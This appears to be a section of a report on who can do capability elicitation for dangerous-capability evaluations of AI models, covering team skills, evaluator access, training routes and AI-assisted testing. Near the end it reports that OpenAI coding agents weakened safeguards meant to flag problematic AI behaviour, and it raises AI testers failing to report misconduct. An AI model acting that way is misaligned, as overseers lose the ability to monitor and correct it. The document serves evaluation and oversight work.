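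In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

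Such tasks give testers room to measure further progress, but they make elicitation harder to judge. A program can check the results of thousands of runs of a hacking task, but when an expert has to read every answer, a team can try far fewer prompts and scaffolds before deciding that the model has reached its limit.

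## Who has these skills, and how do people acquire them?

To find out how much a model could help a skilled hacker, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has cybersecurity and AI specialists probe the model together. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, this comes closer to what a sophisticated attacker would do than its automated tests, which often miss the upper limit of a model's ability. Few people know both how to break into a network and how to keep a language model working on the problem for hours.

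### What a team has to be able to do

AISI is large enough to have separate teams for jobs that the staff of a smaller organisation have to share. Its agenda, which dates from 2025, and Barnes's interview with Filan together give a good picture of the skills involved:

- Software and infrastructure engineering. AISI builds mock websites, programming interfaces and networks for its agents to act in. Barnes gave the example of a task that works on a researcher's laptop but becomes impossible in a data centre, because a website there takes the agent for a bot.
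- Post-training. One AISI team writes and automatically improves prompts, builds specialised tools such as ones for analysing compiled programs, compares agent designs and fine-tunes models.
- Experimental statistics. Another team stress-tests the institute's own claims and methods, and works out what it can conclude from very little data.
- Transcript reading. Barnes compared this to judging job candidates. Someone may fail because they read the question in a reasonable way that its author never considered, so the author is badly placed to notice.
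- Expertise in the tested subject. Specialists describe the threat and help design the tasks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that they write the marking guides for automatic graders and score some answers themselves, so that the institute can check the graders against them.

Running trials such as the one with 153 novices also requires experience with human participants. Barnes had run experiments in which people judged debates, and found that participants often misunderstood what she was asking them.

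Combining these skills is expensive even for a small benchmark. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models plan AI experiments, using eight tasks that each took about 30 hours to design and build. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed trial runs, had people and AI systems try to break each task, and had a person attempt it. They also recruited 24 experts, from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to provide a human baseline. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing, so if each expert made one attempt, the baseline alone cost about $219,000.

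### Who holds the skills, and who has the access?

No type of organisation has everything the work requires. The table gives the usual pattern, though individual organisations differ.

| Organisation | Main strengths | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | The weights, training systems, post-training staff and private knowledge of the model | A commercial interest in the result |
| Government institutes | Technical staff, security partners and secret information about threats | Short testing periods and access that the developer controls |
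| Non-profit evaluators | Independence and experience in designing tests | Less access, time and computing, and often limits on what they can publish |
| Specialists in biology or cybersecurity | Knowledge of what would stop a real attacker | Often nobody to build a harness or fine-tune a model |

Developers have the most skill at getting good performance out of their own models, since their products depend on it. OpenAI could test gpt-oss-120b as thoroughly as it did because it already had the training software and people who knew how to use it. But a company can have the skill and not apply it. In 2024, Anthropic left chain-of-thought prompting out of some of its dangerous-capability tests. Barnes said that year that she had no particular reason to think companies had much better private benchmarks.

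AISI shows that a government can build much of the same skill. It has hired staff from leading companies and universities, and some developers give it special access to their fine-tuning services. When it published its agenda, its agent held the best result on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified. Few outside testers have such direct evidence of their skill at elicitation, although public benchmarks are easier to practise on than secret tests of dangerous abilities.

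AISI has much less time with a new model than its developer does. In 2024, it planned to finish its quickest automated tests, including checking and reporting, in one to two weeks. It would spend several weeks on the most thorough work, such as full expert probing, only if earlier results were worrying. The quick tests are also the ones AISI trusts least to show the most a model can do. A model that needs an unusual prompt or scaffold to show an ability could therefore look unremarkable in the first round and never get the closer examination that would have revealed it.

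Non-profits can face even tighter limits. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over 10 business days through an ordinary API. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to determine whether the model had passed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR cannot fairly be blamed for these limits, but they mean the test was not a full check on Anthropic's own work.

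### Closer access in late 2026

Companies have recently begun to give some evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing leading models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it for money.

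METR used high-level access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that AI might be doubling the pace, according to Newsroom America. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

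METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it. This is better than silent editing, but readers still can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its conclusions depend heavily on its own judgement. Employee-like access gives an evaluator much of the information the company has, but other people still don't have it.

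OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the access of an employee. METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few outside groups have the necessary skills and the companies' trust. It also means that a blind spot at METR could affect the outside assessment of both companies.

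### What the EU Code expects of a team

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, teams that evaluate severe risks should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having developed a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method for the risk; or three years of applied work in a relevant field.

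These are reasonable signs of competence, but someone could have any of them and still be poor at elicitation. A more direct check would be to give the team a password-locked model, as METR suggests, and see how much of the hidden ability the team recovers.

The working conditions that the Code sets out for evaluators may do more good. Developers that sign the Code agree to give evaluators adequate access, information, computing and engineering support, partly so that evaluators can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code's example of enough time for most evaluations is 20 business days, twice as long as METR had with Opus 5.5.

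### Why post-training experience transfers

Nathan Lambert, who has led post-training work on open models, explains it in a way that shows why it is good preparation for safety testing. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he argues that post-training mostly extracts and strengthens useful behaviour that a model already learned in its main training. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new engine and chassis and can then make the car much faster by adjusting everything else. His team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 without changing most of its main training.

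On this view, a post-training engineer already does much of a safety tester's job. Both look for abilities that a model shows only sometimes, and for the examples, prompts or rewards that bring them out reliably. Both also learn how often a disappointing score comes from a bad setting. AISI notes that its split between development and test tasks is standard practice in machine learning.

The main objection is that post-training also teaches models new skills. OpenMathInstruct 2 improved a model's mathematics by fine-tuning it on as many as 14.3 million examples. That seems far more than a model should need if it already knows how to solve the problems. Lambert replies that most of the gains came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems has since achieved much better results. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills and that it's hard to know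 when a skill is entirely new. He was writing when Claude 3.7 was Anthropic's latest model, and thought the balance might eventually shift towards teaching.

The experience transfers whichever side is right, because choosing examples, running the training and noticing when it has gone wrong are much the same either way. The disagreement matters more when testers interpret a gain from fine-tuning.

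Post-training work prepares people for only part of capability elicitation. Product teams mostly work on tasks that customers want done, and they can stop when the product is good enough. They seldom have to argue that nobody else could get a higher score from the model, or that a low score means the model is safe.

### How some people came to the work

Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she co-founded METR. Her earlier work included evaluating machine-learning models and testing debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge the answer. She therefore had experience with both models and human participants before she began writing tests for dangerous abilities.

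Nicholas Carlini, who alerted the CORE-Bench maintainers to their scaffold problem, came from academic computer security. He spent years at Google attacking systems that other researchers had declared safe, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In 2018, he, Anish Athalye and David Wagner defeated six of nine recently published defences for image-recognition systems and partly defeated a seventh. The defences had looked strong mainly because their designers had tested them with weak attacks, the same mistake as under-elicitation.

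J.J. Allaire, who led the creation of Inspect, had spent his career making tools for programmers and data analysts. He founded RStudio, the company behind a popular free program for statistical work. Like his earlier products, Inspect had to let researchers write an analysis quickly and let others rerun it.

People can come to evaluation from quite different fields, as these three did. But their careers don't show which background works best, because all three were already accomplished and we rarely hear about people who tried the same move and did badly.

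### How newcomers can learn

Several routes are open to people without such a record, and each teaches a different part of the work:

- ARENA, a training programme in London, publishes its exercises free of charge. In its evaluations chapter, students write a threat model, use a language model to generate test questions, check them for quality, run them in Inspect and build a simple agent.
- Apollo Research's starter guide introduces the main ideas and papers, and encourages beginners to learn by building evaluations of their own.
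- MATS pairs participants with experienced researchers for a project lasting several months. They learn to choose a question and defend a result, which is hard to practise alone.
- Contributors to Inspect's public collection of tests learn to write code that other people can run, and experienced developers review it.
- METR has offered bounties for new agent tasks. A task designer has to think of something that is hard for a model, possible for a person and easy to score.

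Company fellowships are another way to acquire these skills. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program produced a benchmark called TASTE, which tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research.

These routes mostly teach people to design tests, build harnesses and analyse results. Fine-tuning a leading closed model is harder to practise, because few people outside the developer can do it. Open-weight models are a partial substitute. Each TasteVal attempt used at most 40 hours on one advanced processor, or about $100 of computing at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed. A motivated student could afford a few experiments of that size, but not the computing that OpenAI used on gpt-oss-120b.

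Domain knowledge usually takes the longest to acquire. A software engineer can learn to use Inspect in days but would need more than a few months to learn what an experienced virologist knows about why laboratory work fails. Putting the engineer and the virologist on the same team is generally quicker.

### Is there a shortage?

Barnes said in 2024 that the best machine-learning engineers were in short supply for the hardest tests, and that her team struggled to build a hacking task when none of them understood the subject. Hard tasks also take longer to try out, so the team finds its mistakes more slowly.

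She also pointed to a problem with incentives. Much of the work is organising people and checking that a dataset isn't "broken in a bunch of dumb ways". Most researchers would rather do something else, and a careless benchmark earns a reasonable share of the academic credit a careful one would. If she is right, the shortage is partly one of people willing to do tedious work, and training more researchers won't necessarily fix that.

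Other evidence suggests that organisations can find people when they make an effort. AISI has grown since its founding in November 2023 into what it describes as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. The number of working weeks contributed to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

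None of this measures the supply of evaluators directly. OpenAI's figure covers all its safety work, and people who move into safety from elsewhere in a company may need time to learn to test for dangerous capabilities. A count of job vacancies would miss much of the problem, because an organisation can fill every post and still have nobody who would notice a subtle error in a biology test. Better evidence would be how long specialist posts stay empty, how many people from the training programmes still do this work a few years later, and how often a second team finds large capability gains the first missed.

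### How much of the work can AI do?

AI already does a good deal of the engineering. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

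Success rates also varied widely around the average, in ways that matter for evaluation work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. A test team needs both skills, because it has to notice when a fine-tuning run goes wrong and needs reliable software to run the model through thousands of attempts.

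OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote. But the agents were very good at fixing faults in research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. If this skill carries over to test harnesses, AI could considerably reduce the number of spurious failures.

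TasteVal comes closer to the judgement that elicitation requires. The model under test never writes code. It describes an experiment, another model carries it out and reports the result, and the first model decides what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing that the best human attempt and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing / model's computing

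The multiplier is the processor time an expert needs to reach a score divided by the processor time the model needs, so it is 2 if the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since the tasks include fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts, a model this good at choosing experiments could probably also help a tester search for better elicitation methods.

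In the transcripts, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. An AI tester that skips these checks could adopt a series of prompts that scored well by chance and finish with a setup no better than the original.

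This may partly be an elicitation problem. When a scaffold made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, the model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped.

Two models also did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks. Their multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on these sets often predicted the real result poorly. The newer model was therefore better at a basic part of evaluation engineering, though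 neither had to design a test for a dangerous ability.

AI still seems weak at deciding what to test. Models designed useless evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues, and on the TASTE benchmark, Fable 5 chose the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred in 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which helps explain why models have improved faster at running experiments than at judging which ones are worthwhile.

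For now, AI seems most useful to people who already have the skill. In METR's pilot, the task that people finished sooner with the newer model was speeding up a fine-tuning program, which is ordinary work for an elicitation team. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.5 read the full record of every run for cheating, then checked each flagged case themselves. This saved a great deal of reading, but because they checked only the flagged cases, they could easily have missed any cheating that the model missed.

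Giving more of the work to AI also creates a risk that human testers don't, because a model that shares training with the one it tests may share its blind spots or fail to report its misconduct. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Testers can reduce this risk by using models from different developers and having people check a random sample of the work, including runs where the AI found nothing wrong.

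Attackers can use the same help. The best model in TasteVal cost $282 per attempt, including computing, and a criminal who knows little about fine-tuning could soon pay an agent to do it. If so, testers will have to stop assuming that a low-skilled attacker is also bad at elicitation, and the relevant score for that attacker will move closer to what a professional team can reach.
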